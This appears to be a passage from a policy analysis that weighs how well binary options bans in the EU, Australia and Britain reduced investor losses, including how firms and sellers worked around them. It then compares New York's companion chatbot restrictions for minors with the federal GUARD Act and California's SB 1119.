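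Europeans moving to Australian firms because of the EU ban probably doesn't explain the whole rise in trading in 2018, since ESMA's ban applied only from 2 July. If trading had continued at the old rate until then, the first half of the year would have produced 17.5 million trades, leaving 122.5 million for the second half. Trading would have had to jump to seven times its previous rate as soon as the ban began.

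ESMA announced the ban in late March, so some firms may have moved clients early. Even so, the ban is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The market was already growing quickly before the EU-wide ban, and the number of clients at Cypriot firms had nearly tripled between 2015 and mid-2017. Some of the foreign clients lived outside Europe. ASIC gave Japan as an example, and Japan's regulator had warned about Highlow Markets and other unregistered firms in November 2015. European clients may account for part of the growth after July 2018, but ASIC published neither half-yearly figures nor a breakdown by country.

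In April 2019, ASIC warned firms against providing unauthorised services to clients in places that restricted binary options, including Europe, Japan, North America and China. Some firms then stopped trading with clients there. The number of retail clients at licensed binary options firms fell from more than 280,000 to fewer than 12,000.

More than 95% of the remaining clients lived in Australia, so fewer than 600 were foreigners. If the number of Australian clients had not changed much, about 96% of the original 280,000 had lived abroad. Licensed firms in Australia had therefore been selling mainly to foreigners, many of them in places where regulators restricted the product. The total could include a few thousand Europeans or many more.

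The warning probably worked because the firms did not want to lose their Australian licences, which a French or German regulator could not revoke. It also helped enforce other countries' rules with unusually little effort, before ASIC had banned the product in Australia.

But the figures cover only clients of licensed firms. Someone who lost an account in Sydney could have opened another with a seller that had no licence anywhere. Three respondents predicted that Australians would do that if ASIC banned binary options. ASIC answered that it would keep warning the public and looking for unlicensed sellers, but admitted that such warnings often don't change what retail clients do.

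### Moving to other products

By September 2018, ESMA knew that firms were starting to offer other speculative investments. This is legal if the new product falls outside the definition of a binary option. Whether it means the ban failed depends on whether the substitute is less harmful.

ASIC expected former binary options clients to move to CFDs, exchange-traded options or shares, and thought this would be better for them because these products have some use beyond a short bet. This argument is reasonable for shares, because shareholders can benefit from a company's growth. It is weaker for CFDs, on which most retail accounts also lose money, although by then ASIC had limited the leverage that firms could offer.

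Some respondents told ESMA that firms were repackaging restricted products in a different legal form. One pointed to turbo certificates, which are securities that give an investor leveraged exposure to a price and become worthless if that price crosses a set barrier. The concern was mainly that CFD clients would use them to get round the leverage limits. Turbo certificates did become a problem for regulators in their own right. BaFin tightened its rules on them in June 2026, and private investors had lost €6,358 on average, according to *Im Schnitt 6.358 Euro Verlust bei Privatanlegern* (Werther, 2026) in the German investment magazine Börse Online. But this average does not show how many, if any, of those investors had switched from binary options.

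Firms could also exploit the exemption for some 90-day binary options, as ESMA recognised when it wrote the exemption. A firm could issue a contract long enough to qualify but set its barrier very close to the current market price. Small price movements would then change the contract's value sharply, which would encourage clients to trade it over short periods, much as they had traded the old product. ESMA promised to watch for this but did not report that any firm had done it.

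### Event contracts and prediction markets

A firm can also offer the same payout under another name. On a prediction market, people trade "event contracts" on questions such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates. The contract pays a fixed sum if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. The law firm Katten's *Predictable* cites an estimate that worldwide trading exceeds $21.4 billion a month, much of it on American platforms.

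On 3 July 2026, ESMA issued a public statement on how the binary options bans apply to prediction market contracts. It told firms that a contract's commercial name is irrelevant and that they must examine how each contract works. A firm also cannot avoid the bans by paying interest on the client's money, because the bet still has only two outcomes. ESMA (2026) described the statement as a reminder of existing rules, prompted by the growing popularity of prediction markets.

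The bans cover an event contract only if it is a financial instrument, which depends on what the contract is about. EU law lists the relevant subjects, which include securities, currencies, interest rates, commodities and official economic statistics. A firm therefore cannot sell a retail client a contract that costs €60 and pays €100 if German inflation exceeds 2% next month, because inflation is an official statistic. A contract on whether Germany will win a football match would normally fall outside the ban, even with the same price, payout and odds. National gambling law may cover it instead, or the EU's rules on crypto-assets if the seller issues it as a digital token.

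Firms can therefore escape the definition easily by offering bets on a different kind of event, although it is very hard to escape by just renaming the product. Someone who wants to make a quick bet may be as happy to bet on a football match as on the inflation rate.

Prediction markets grew mainly in the United States, and many work differently from the firms that ESMA investigated, so it would be unfair to treat them as merely an attempt to dodge the EU ban. A typical prediction market matches users with one another. If one user pays €60 for "yes" and another pays €40 for "no", the winner receives the €100, minus any fees. The platform does not need either of them to lose. Users as a group lose only the fees, so ESMA's mathematical argument against the old binary options is much weaker here. The bans still apply because they define the product by its payout, regardless of who profits.

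There seems to have been little legal retail business for the statement to stop. Europe had no licensed prediction markets at the time, according to Chepkova's *Europe Has No Licensed Prediction Markets. ESMA Just Raised the Entry Bar* (2026). Tupikova's *ESMA Finds Prediction Markets Rife With Inside Trading and Unauthorised in EU* (2026), in iGaming Times, reported that ESMA's risk report in September found the biggest platforms still had no EU authorisation. They would need it to sell event contracts that count as financial instruments, even to professional clients.

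The reported enforcement has come from gambling regulators. On 26 May, more than a month before ESMA's statement, Spain's government blocked Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the largest prediction markets, for operating without gambling licences, according to Reuters' *Spain blocks prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi over lack of gambling licences* (2026). The block was due to last three or four months while officials investigated.

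According to the law firm Matheson, some operators agreed to block Irish users, and Ireland's gambling regulator threatened to seek court orders against others. Germany's gambling regulator warned in August that most event contracts were illegal there (Mamudi, 2026, *German gambling regulator warns against prediction markets*). ESMA's statement may still have been useful because it helped gambling regulators make their case (Bjoerck, 2026, *How Europe is calling time on prediction markets' regulatory free ride*).

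Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Lobbies London and Brussels to Have Event Contracts Called Finance*, reported that Polymarket has lobbied officials in both cities to put its contracts under financial regulators. That might free it from gambling licences, but once a contract with a yes-or-no payout counts as a financial instrument, the ban on selling it to retail clients applies, unless regulators change that too.

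Other firms have repackaged the contracts as structured notes, which are securities whose return depends on another asset. Marex and Otala offer these notes to European firms that cannot buy event contracts directly, according to *Issuers wrap prediction market bets for European clients* (Siponmaa and Bartholomew, 2026). Sales to professional investors do not breach the retail ban. A firm that offered such a note to ordinary investors would have to check whether the note itself met the definition, since ESMA's statement also covers financial instruments with similar characteristics.

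### Sellers who ignored the law

Some sellers did not try to stay within any definition. Fraudsters took deposits for binary options that they never intended to honour, and some offered no real product at all. British victims lost £59.4 million between 2012 and 2017, an average of nearly £29,000 each, which is many times the average loss on a real binary options account in Britain. ASIC noted that Australia's consumer regulator found an average loss of A$43,000 from binary options scams in 2017.

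These averages come from people who reported the fraud. Someone who loses a large sum is more likely to report it than someone who loses a small deposit, so the true average is probably lower. Total losses could still be higher than the reported total, because many victims never report the fraud.

Banning a product category does little directly to stop sellers who were already breaking the law, but it makes the public message much simpler. Before a ban, an investor has to check whether a seller has a licence, whereas afterwards any offer of an ordinary binary option to a retail client is a warning sign. ASIC hoped that publicity about its ban would reduce fraud in this way, but it did not try to estimate by how much.

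Regulators had already tried to tackle unlicensed sellers one at a time. ASIC publicly warned about a website called Titantrade in 2016, reviewed app stores for unlicensed binary options apps in 2017 and, in 2018, permanently banned two people from financial services after courts convicted them of running a fraudulent sales operation. However, a fraudster can replace a website far more quickly than a regulator can close one.

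Many of the companies and call centres that sold binary options to foreigners operated from Israel. In 2016 Israel's securities regulator stopped firms from offering the product to Israelis, but they could still sell it abroad. In October 2017 the Israeli parliament banned the industry from operating in the country, wherever its customers lived.

Israel's law was easier to enforce than a ban in the customer's country. Israeli police can search an office in Tel Aviv, which French police cannot easily do, and they can also question the staff and trace the bank accounts. The law also barred firms in Israel from selling to foreigners even if the foreigner had contacted the firm first.

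A government can close only the offices on its own territory. A call centre needs little more than telephones, software and people who speak the customers' languages, so its owners can reopen in another country or switch to selling a different investment. Israel had a reason to act because fraud aimed at foreigners was damaging its reputation, and Australia had one because its regulator, ASIC, wanted good relations with regulators elsewhere. A country that gains tax revenue and jobs from such an industry, and hears few complaints from its own citizens, may see less reason to intervene.

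### What the rule against circumvention could reach

Article 2 of ESMA's ban was the clause that prohibited knowing and intentional circumvention.

Suppose a licensed broker in Cyprus stops selling binary options and emails its retail clients a link to a Caribbean sister company that offers the same contracts. Article 2 is a strong answer if the broker argues that it no longer sells anything illegal, because the email's purpose is to keep the clients trading a banned product. The rule could apply even if the plan failed, since it covers an activity's object as well as its effect.

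The words "knowingly and intentionally" narrow the rule, so it would not cover a payment company that handled the island firm's deposits without knowing what they were for. If the company suspected the truth but avoided asking, a regulator would have to prove what its staff knew, and staff who are careful about what they write down leave little evidence.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the routes that EU law expressly allows. A wealthy, experienced trader who becomes a professional client to keep buying binary options escapes the ban, but has a legal right to do so. Article 2 does not specify when a firm that encourages this change is circumventing the ban. ESMA discussed abuses of professional status in a July 2019 statement, but addressed it to CFD firms. ESMA left the supervision of individual firms to national regulators.

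Article 2 also didn't solve the problem of enforcing the ban against companies outside the EU. A company with no office, staff or assets in the EU could break Article 2 as easily as it broke the ban, and an EU regulator would have the same trouble collecting a fine.

The rules also left a gap inside the EU. In January 2017, a year before it could use its new power, ESMA warned that product intervention did not cover fund management companies, so a company distributing its own funds might be able to sell retail clients a type of product that other firms could not. In 2020 ESMA was still asking the European Commission to clarify the point.

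## What the binary options bans achieved

A ban on binary options could close the legal market, reduce customers' total losses, or leave customers better off. Regulators have good evidence that the bans closed the legal market, but this does not guarantee either of the other outcomes.

Suppose a client loses A$1,000 a year on binary options and Australia then bans them. The amounts below are invented.

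| What the client does next | Yearly loss on legal binary options | Total yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the money in a bank | A$0 | A$0 |
| Trades CFDs with a licensed firm | A$0 | A$700 |
| Opens an account with an unlicensed foreign seller | A$0 | A$1,500 |

The legal market closes in all three cases, but the client's total loss rises in the last one. Whether the client is better off also depends on things that don't appear in trading accounts, such as whether they enjoyed trading or needed the money for rent.

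### The end of the legal market in Europe

ESMA found few breaches of the ban in its 2020 review for the European Commission. It also reported that the EU no longer had an authorised retail market in binary options. National regulators had authorised no new firms to offer them.

This is strong evidence that the legal market closed, because national regulators know which firms they license. But ESMA gave no figure for what former binary options clients later lost on other products or with foreign sellers.

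Firms were still selling CFDs, so ESMA could collect figures on their clients. Compared with a year earlier, there were fewer retail accounts, less trading and less client money at stake. Clients paid lower costs on average and fewer accounts fell into debt, but the share of profitable accounts stayed about the same. ESMA could not collect similar figures for binary options because the ban had removed the clients from the firms' records. A ban that closes a market more completely leaves the regulator less able to learn from licensed firms what happens to customers.

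While preparing its own ban, Australia's regulator, ASIC, summarised ESMA's review as finding that the measures had been effective. That summary is fair if "effective" means that licensed firms stopped selling binary options, but ESMA had not shown that clients' total losses fell.

The ban also limited investors' choice of other products. Issuers and exchanges told ESMA they had been unsure whether the ban covered certain warrants, including the inline warrants that ESMA later exempted. Issuers received conflicting legal opinions, so they acted differently from one another. ESMA welcomed a suggestion to give examples of products that fall outside any future measure.

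### Australia's test of "significant detriment"

ASIC can ban a financial product if it is satisfied that the product has caused, or is likely to cause, "significant detriment" to retail clients. The law requires ASIC to consider the nature and extent of the detriment, its impact on clients, and their actual or potential financial losses.

ASIC's test is easier to meet than ESMA's, which also required proof that existing rules did not solve the problem. One respondent argued that ASIC should use its power only as a last resort, and should first see how well the new product design rules worked once they took effect in October 2021. ASIC disagreed because Parliament had created the power so that ASIC could act before more people were harmed.

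ASIC's *Product intervention order in relation to binary options* (2021) relied mainly on evidence of financial losses. In ASIC's 2017 review, about 80% of clients had lost money, and individual losses in and around 2019 ranged from less than A$500 to more than A$100,000. ASIC estimated future losses by repeating ESMA's probability calculation and comparing the result with Australian trading data.

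One firm's records fit the calculation well. In an average week, 67% of its Australian clients lost money. ASIC reported in its impact statement that the share rose to 74% over three months and 78% over a year. Only 2.7% of clients made a profit of A$500 or more over the year.

ASIC had much less evidence of how the losses affected people's lives. A community health organisation described family stress and difficulty paying bills, but ASIC could not quantify either. Of the 44 consumers who commented on binary options, 33 supported the ban, though none of them gave evidence that the product had harmed them.

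Six of the 11 opponents of the ban said they understood binary options and traded them for profit, and nobody said they traded for entertainment. If that is typical, most clients lost little of value when ASIC banned the product, since few made the profit they wanted. But people may be reluctant to tell a financial regulator that they trade for fun.

The legal test concerns harm from the product, so ASIC could meet it without showing what clients would do after a ban. ASIC still had to explain why a ban was an appropriate remedy, and it forecast that Australians would save at least A$6.7 million a year, which was its estimate of their current net losses at the firms that had supplied data. The forecast therefore assumed that clients would lose nothing on whatever they bought instead, although ASIC expected clients to move some of the money to other investments.

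### Why "fully effective" was almost guaranteed

The Australian ban took effect on 3 May 2021. To evaluate it, ASIC collected data from five licensed issuers for the 13 months before that date and the eight months after.

Before the ban, between 74% and 77% of active retail clients lost money. Loss-making accounts lost A$15.7 million in total and profitable ones gained A$1.7 million, a net loss of A$14 million, or about A$13 million a year. That is nearly twice the saving ASIC had forecast, probably in part because the forecast left out some firms.

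After the ban, retail clients made no losses or profits on binary options with licensed issuers, which ASIC (2022) said was "as expected". ASIC (2022) extended the ban until October 2031 and called it "fully effective" in preventing retail clients from losing money on binary options in Australia.

That conclusion follows almost by definition. The ban stopped licensed issuers from selling binary options to retail clients, and ASIC then counted retail clients' losses on binary options from those same issuers. If the issuers obeyed, the total had to be zero. By this measure, all three outcomes in the invented example above would count as complete successes.

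The zero shows that the five issuers complied, which ASIC could not have assumed, but it doesn't measure clients' losses elsewhere. Similarly, a regulator that banned the companion chatbot Pip for minors and then counted minors' conversations with Pip could report zero even if every teenager had moved to another chatbot.

CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, cited the fall to zero when it supported extending the ban. Based on its review, ASIC certified in July 2022 that the ban was working effectively and efficiently. Because it gave this certification to the government office that oversees impact statements, ASIC did not have to prepare a new impact statement. It had received only three public submissions, from a former issuer of binary options, a consumer group and a law association.

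After May 2021, 68% of wholesale clients, whom ASIC's ban did not cover, lost money on binary options. The product had evidently not become a good investment, so retail clients would probably have kept losing money on it without the ban.

The share of clients who lost money was 68% among wholesale clients over eight months and 74% among retail clients over 13 months. Because that share tends to rise with time, the difference does not show that wholesale clients traded better. Wholesale clients' results also cannot show what former retail clients did with their money.

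ASIC could have looked for some of those former clients at firms it already supervised. Three of the four providers still in the market before the ban did most of their business in other products, so their records might have shown whether binary options clients moved to CFDs and how much they then lost. The provider with the largest share of the market sold only binary options, so its clients would have been harder to trace.

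Even so, Australians' total losses probably fell. The ban would have saved them nothing only if they lost an extra A$13 million a year on substitutes. Many clients traded only briefly (the median client at one provider left after 125 days), so a lasting ban mainly protects people who would otherwise have become new clients. These people seem less likely to look for a foreign seller than clients who have just lost an account. The fall in losses is a reasonable inference from the data, but nobody has measured it.

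### The British savings forecast

The FCA expected Britain's ban to save retail clients up to £17 million a year. It calculated this figure by adding together the profits and losses of retail clients at the four firms that had issued binary options in Britain before ESMA's ban. The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2019) used the result both as the revenue that firms would lose and as the money that clients would save.

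The £17 million saving was a forecast. The FCA's rule could not have saved that much immediately, because ESMA's ban had already stopped the four firms from selling binary options in July 2018. The FCA assumed they would start again if ESMA's ban ended and Britain did not replace it.

The estimate also assumed that clients would not lose the money elsewhere. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (2019), which checks the government's impact estimates, accepted the cost calculation and praised the evidence of consumer losses. But it said the FCA should have discussed whether clients would move to firms outside British and EU rules, and how that would affect their welfare.

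The official summary made the ban look worse than the FCA's reasoning implied. It gave a net value of minus £128.8 million over ten years both for business and overall, so it apparently counted the firms' lost revenue but left out the equal saving for clients.

The FCA proposed restrictions on CFDs at the same time, and forecast that these would reduce retail clients' losses by between £267.4 million and £450.7 million a year, roughly 16 to 27 times the £17 million it expected the binary options ban to save. The difference between the low and high CFD forecasts is more than ten times that saving.

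This does not mean that restrictions work better than bans, because far more money was at stake in CFDs. But it shows that a ban can be the strictest measure available and still prevent only a small part of a sector's losses. A regulator with limited staff might reasonably have dealt with CFDs first.

### Traders' losses after limits on leverage

Restrictions are easier to evaluate than bans because many clients stay with licensed firms. Australia's limits on CFD leverage took effect in March 2021, five weeks before its binary options ban. ASIC's *Extension of the CFD product intervention order* (2021) compared data from 59 issuers for the year before the limits and the three months after.

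Retail clients' net losses fell from an average of A$372 million a quarter to A$22 million. Over the first six months, they averaged A$33 million a quarter, 91% lower than before, according to ASIC (2022). The share of retail accounts that lost money fell from 64% to 50%, while 63% of wholesale accounts, which the limits did not cover, still lost money. ASIC also found that the share of losing retail accounts had fallen even after allowing for market volatility.

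This is better evidence than the zero for binary options, but it doesn't show how much retail clients lost in total. The number of active retail accounts fell by 29% from the previous quarter, largely because foreign clients left, and ASIC's data did not cover any losses those clients made with foreign brokers. But losses fell by 94%, so the departures could explain most of the fall only if the clients who left had been losing far more on average than those who stayed.

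The later results were less encouraging. ASIC (2026) reported that 68% of retail CFD investors lost money in the 2024 financial year, with losses of more than A$458 million. These annual figures can't be compared directly with the earlier quarterly ones, partly because more traders end up with a loss over a longer period. But they are a good reason not to judge a rule by its first few months.

ASIC also found that more than half the CFD sector had broken the restrictions. Firms had offered clients discounts on the required deposit if they bet simultaneously that a price would rise and that it would fall. Clients could not profit from these opposing bets but paid more in funding costs. Firms find it harder to exploit details like this under a complete ban, an advantage the savings forecasts do not include.

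The strongest causal evidence comes from the United States, which in October 2010 capped leverage in retail currency trading at 50 to 1 for major currencies and 20 to 1 for others. European brokers could still offer more, so *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) used European traders as a comparison group. The paper used individual trading records from nearly 50 brokerages, collected by a social network for traders.

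Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among Europeans from the change among Americans:

effect of the cap = (Americans after − Americans before) − (Europeans after − Europeans before)

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes any improvement that calmer markets gave both groups equally. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the cap. Heimer and Simsek tested that assumption by checking for false effects at other dates, and the results supported it.

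The cap reduced monthly trading volume by 23%. It improved returns by 18 percentage points a month for the fifth of traders who used the most leverage. Americans in this group had been losing an average of 44% a month, so the cap removed about 40% of their losses. It had no significant effect on the returns of traders who used little leverage.

The traders lost less mainly because they traded less and so paid less in trading costs. They did not seem to get better at predicting exchange rates. The regulator had announced its plan in January 2010, but the announcement alone did not change how much people traded or lost, which suggests that a warning would not have been enough.

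Some traders looked for risk in other ways. Heimer's *Leverage Constraints, Profitability, and Risk-Shifting* found that the Americans traded more often on days when large price movements were expected. Their returns remained as volatile as before, but their average losses fell. People can therefore undo part of a rule's intended effect by finding substitutes and still benefit financially from the rule.

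Heimer and Imas, in *Doing Less with More*, found another reason for the improvement. Traders with less leverage were more willing to close losing positions instead of holding them and hoping for a recovery. The same thing happened in an experimental market. A ban on binary options would not bring this benefit, because most of those contracts expire within minutes.

These studies are about a limit on a product that stayed on sale, so they cannot show how much people lose after a complete ban. The records came from traders who used one particular social network and would not include losses at brokerages outside it. The studies do show that a rule can reduce losses among risk-seeking traders even when other ways to take risks remain.

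### When smaller losses make people better off

Economists usually assume that people benefit from trades they freely choose, but this is hard to apply to speculation, because both sides may expect to win. Suppose two people each bet €100 on the gold price and each pay a €5 fee. One gains €95 and the other loses €105, so together they are €10 poorer whoever is right.

Heimer and Simsek used this reasoning to argue that the leverage cap improved welfare, because less trading meant society used less labour and equipment to arrange bets. Their argument did not depend on which traders had the better forecasts.

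The argument also supports a binary options ban, but it implies a smaller gain than £17 million a year. Society saves only what the firms spent on staff, computers and advertising, and only if those resources are put to better use. Counting the whole £17 million as a benefit also requires ESMA's assumption that a client's loss matters more than a firm's.

### What a causal test would need

No published study seems to have followed binary options clients across other products after a ban. A good study would measure the same people's losses on binary options, CFDs, cryptocurrencies and gambling, and to unlicensed sellers, and compare them with the losses of similar people in a place without a ban. The figures below are invented to show why the other losses and the comparison group both matter.

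| Average yearly loss per person | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with a ban, binary options | €500 | €0 | −€500 |
| Country with a ban, all other products | €300 | €650 | +€350 |
| Country with a ban, total | €800 | €650 | −€150 |
| Country without a ban, total | €800 | €750 | −€50 |

The ban saved €100 per person. Losses across binary options and the other products fell by €150, but they also fell by €50 in the country without a ban, perhaps because markets were calmer. A regulator that counted only binary options would report a saving of €500.

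Researchers could have made this comparison between Europe and Australia. From July 2018 to May 2021, EU firms could not sell ordinary binary options to retail clients, but Australian firms could still sell them to Australians. With permission to use bank records, researchers could have compared payments to brokers, gambling companies and known unlicensed sellers in both places. They would have needed to check that losses had followed similar trends before 2018 and allow for other changes, especially the EU's restrictions on CFDs, which began a month after the binary options ban.

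Following former clients would miss the people whom a ban stops from ever trading binary options. Researchers would also need a sample of likely customers, such as young adults who had recently opened an online trading account, whether or not they had ever bought a binary option. To find out whether these people were better off, they would have to ask about debts, stress and what they had wanted from trading.

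## Companion chatbots for minors: New York's law and the federal bill

Companion chatbots are harder to identify than binary options, which a regulator can recognise by their payout. American legislators who want to protect children from these chatbots have tried two approaches. New York's law lists things that a chatbot may not do with a minor. The GUARD Act, a bill before the U.S. Senate, would define a class of chatbots and bar minors from using them.

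### What New York forbids

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans companies from offering "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18. The text published by the New York State Senate sorts these features into twelve groups. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the chatbot may not do | Example |
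|---|---|
| Suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions | "I was sad all day" |
| Imply a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "As your best friend, I think..." |
| Present outputs as its own opinions, or make emotional appeals | "Please don't go yet" |
| Flatter the user | "You're the cleverest person I talk to" |
| Raise the user's emotions without being asked | "You seem lonely tonight" |
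| Use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago | Mentioning last week's break-up |
| Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Denying that it is software |
| Simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general adds by regulation | Depends on the regulation |
| Promote or assist suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Tips for hiding weight loss |
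| Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell your parents about us" |
| Put engagement ahead of its own safety limits | Prolonging a dangerous conversation |
| Produce or assist sexually explicit material | Sexual role-play |

The list covers encouraging self-harm, which few people would defend, but it also covers some ordinary conversation. If a teenager asks which of two essay openings is better, the chatbot can probably say that the second is clearer, but not "I prefer the second". That looks like a personal opinion, which the law forbids even when the user asks for one.

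The limit on memory could make some conversations less safe. Suppose a fourteen-year-old mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks for a biscuit recipe in a new session on Tuesday. The chatbot would not be allowed to use what it learned about the allergy. The drafters were presumably thinking of chatbots like Pip, the imaginary companion that brings up what a user confided last week, but they wrote no exception for safety.

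A company may offer the listed features only after it has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Until then, adults also get the child's version, as Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*.

A company can accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires it to keep it.

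Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, although an earlier version would have let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation. The law does not define what counts as one violation, but it forbids providing the features "to a covered user", so a court might count each user separately. On that reading, a company that offered the features to 1,000 minors could owe up to $25 million. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on that data, which might cost a large developer more than the penalty.

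### Why this is not a ban on companions

Many descriptions of the law make it sound like a category ban. Yanes's (2026) headline, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, is fairly close to the law's text. The summary above LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* refers to "banning companion chatbots for children". The sponsor's own committee announcement, the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, made the bill sound even more like a category ban.

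But the law does not require any company to turn minors away. Pip's maker could keep its fifteen-year-old customer if it removed the forbidden features. That would eliminate most of Pip, whereas a homework assistant would lose much less.

The law also covers any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That describes ChatGPT and every similar general-purpose chatbot. The definition expressly includes AI companions but isn't limited to them, as Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) noted. The bill's title probably added to the confusion, since it referred to "chatbots" in the New York State Senate's first print and refers to "companions" in the final one.

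There are three exemptions. A company may use the listed features in a chatbot that it offers solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. General-purpose chatbots don't meet that condition because they can discuss almost anything. The third exemption, for systems a business uses internally, does not have that condition.

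Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined. Gluck questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A companion's flattery, for example, can use the same words as a teacher's honest praise. The attorney general could clarify such terms by regulation, but companies had only about nine weeks between the signing and the start date.

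### What the GUARD Act would ban

The GUARD Act's sponsors changed its text substantially between introducing the bill in October 2025 and getting it through committee, so accounts of it often disagree. The U.S. Senate printed both versions in one document.

| | As introduced, October 2025 | Committee version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a chatbot an AI companion | Human-like responses and a design that encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Behaviour that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction, plus one further test |
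| Who must prove their age | Users of every AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Maximum civil penalty | $100,000 per violation | $250,000 per violation |
| Maximum fine for the new crimes | $100,000 per offence | $250,000 per offence |

A chatbot can meet the further test by showing persistent affection, engaging with the user's emotional disclosures, or keeping up a persona and posing as a being or character.

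On the day the ban started, companies would have to freeze every existing AI companion account until the user proved they were an adult. A company could check an identity document or rely on verified age information from a bank, an app store or the user's operating system. It could also use another commercially reasonable method, but a typed date of birth would not be enough by itself. Companies would have to repeat the checks periodically.

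The new crimes would apply to all chatbots, not only companions. It would be an offence to offer a chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill or injure themselves. The 2025 version also covered chatbots that merely posed a risk of soliciting sexual conduct from minors.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May. The Senate had still not voted on it in early December. On the day of the committee vote, two House members introduced a companion bill (Office of Congressman Blake Moore, *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes one of them first.

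Senators may not agree on a category ban, despite the unanimous vote. In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a broader child-safety framework for chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported that a bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children. In August, another Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals, some of which deal with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that these proposals conflict with a package the House has already passed.

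If the GUARD Act passed, it would leave in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does. Whether New York's law meets that standard is debatable, because it restricts more chatbots than the federal bill but still lets minors use a stripped-down companion.

### Four chatbots under both definitions

Four hypothetical products show how differently the two texts work. The first is a romance app whose characters declare their love. The second is a homework tutor for every school subject, presented as a cartoon character called Professor Otter. The third is a warrior who accompanies the player in a fantasy game, with dialogue that generative AI produces during play. The last is a general-purpose chatbot that a teenager has asked to act as a friend.

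| Product | New York's law | GUARD Act, committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Romance app | Covered, and loses nearly all its functions for minors | Covered, so minors may not use it |
| Homework tutor with a persona | Probably covered, and must drop much of the persona | Unclear |
| Game character | Covered, and may not seem alive | Probably covered if it acts as the player's friend |
| General-purpose chatbot acting as a friend | Covered, and must decline the role | Probably covered, with unclear effects on the rest of the product |

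The romance app is easy. Both texts plainly cover it, and a minor would lose the romance under either.

Professor Otter is harder to classify. New York's exemption for research or technical assistance might include tutoring, but a tutor for every school subject is hardly confined to one purpose. Without the exemption, the otter could not say that it was proud of a pupil or act as the pupil's teacher. The GUARD Act would cover the otter only if the otter simulated a lasting relationship or emotional interaction. Repeatedly comforting a pupil who panics before exams might meet that test, though having a persona would not be enough by itself.

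New York's law forbids a chatbot to suggest that it is a "real or fictional" character who is human or alive, and it has no exemption for games. Read literally, it prohibits an AI-generated warrior in a game from complaining about being tired, although a character with prewritten lines could do so because it involves no generative AI. The GUARD Act would exclude the warrior if it gave only contextualised replies and could not discuss anything outside a narrow purpose. California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, deals with games more directly by excluding game characters that can discuss only the game and cannot talk about subjects such as self-harm.

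General-purpose chatbots are the most important case because so many people use them. Under New York's law, a general-purpose chatbot would have to decline to play a friend but could still help with algebra. Under the GUARD Act, it could count as an AI companion if it replied sympathetically when a teenager confided in it. The bill does not settle whether that label would apply only to those conversations or to the whole product. If it applied to the whole product, the company would have to freeze every account and bar minors from the algebra help too.

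To avoid that result, a company would have a strong reason to train its chatbot to respond coolly to minors' feelings. The GUARD Act could therefore work like a feature ban for general-purpose chatbots, much as New York's law works like a category ban for Pip.

The test in the 2025 version of the bill was what the chatbot was designed to encourage, which a regulator could investigate through advertisements and internal documents. But a company could insist that it had designed an assistant, even if many people treated it as a girlfriend. The committee chose to judge chatbots by their behaviour, just as EU regulators judged contracts by their payout rather than their name. That worked for binary options because the payout was fixed when the client bought the contract, whereas a chatbot's behaviour can change from one message to the next.

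### California's alternative

In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, a bill that came close to a ban. According to the legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), it would have forbidden companies to offer children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any generative chatbot might occasionally produce such output, so few companies could have been confident that theirs was legal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and a later analysis by the legislature quotes his objection to "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

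On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a different bill, SB 1119. From 1 July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot in the state, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters (2026). Earlier drafts required a yearly assessment, and some accounts of the law still describe one. The company must also submit to independent audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

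The attorney general can request audit reports only for cause and must keep them confidential, so the public will not see them. But public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm or the child's parents. New York's new law does not give families this right.

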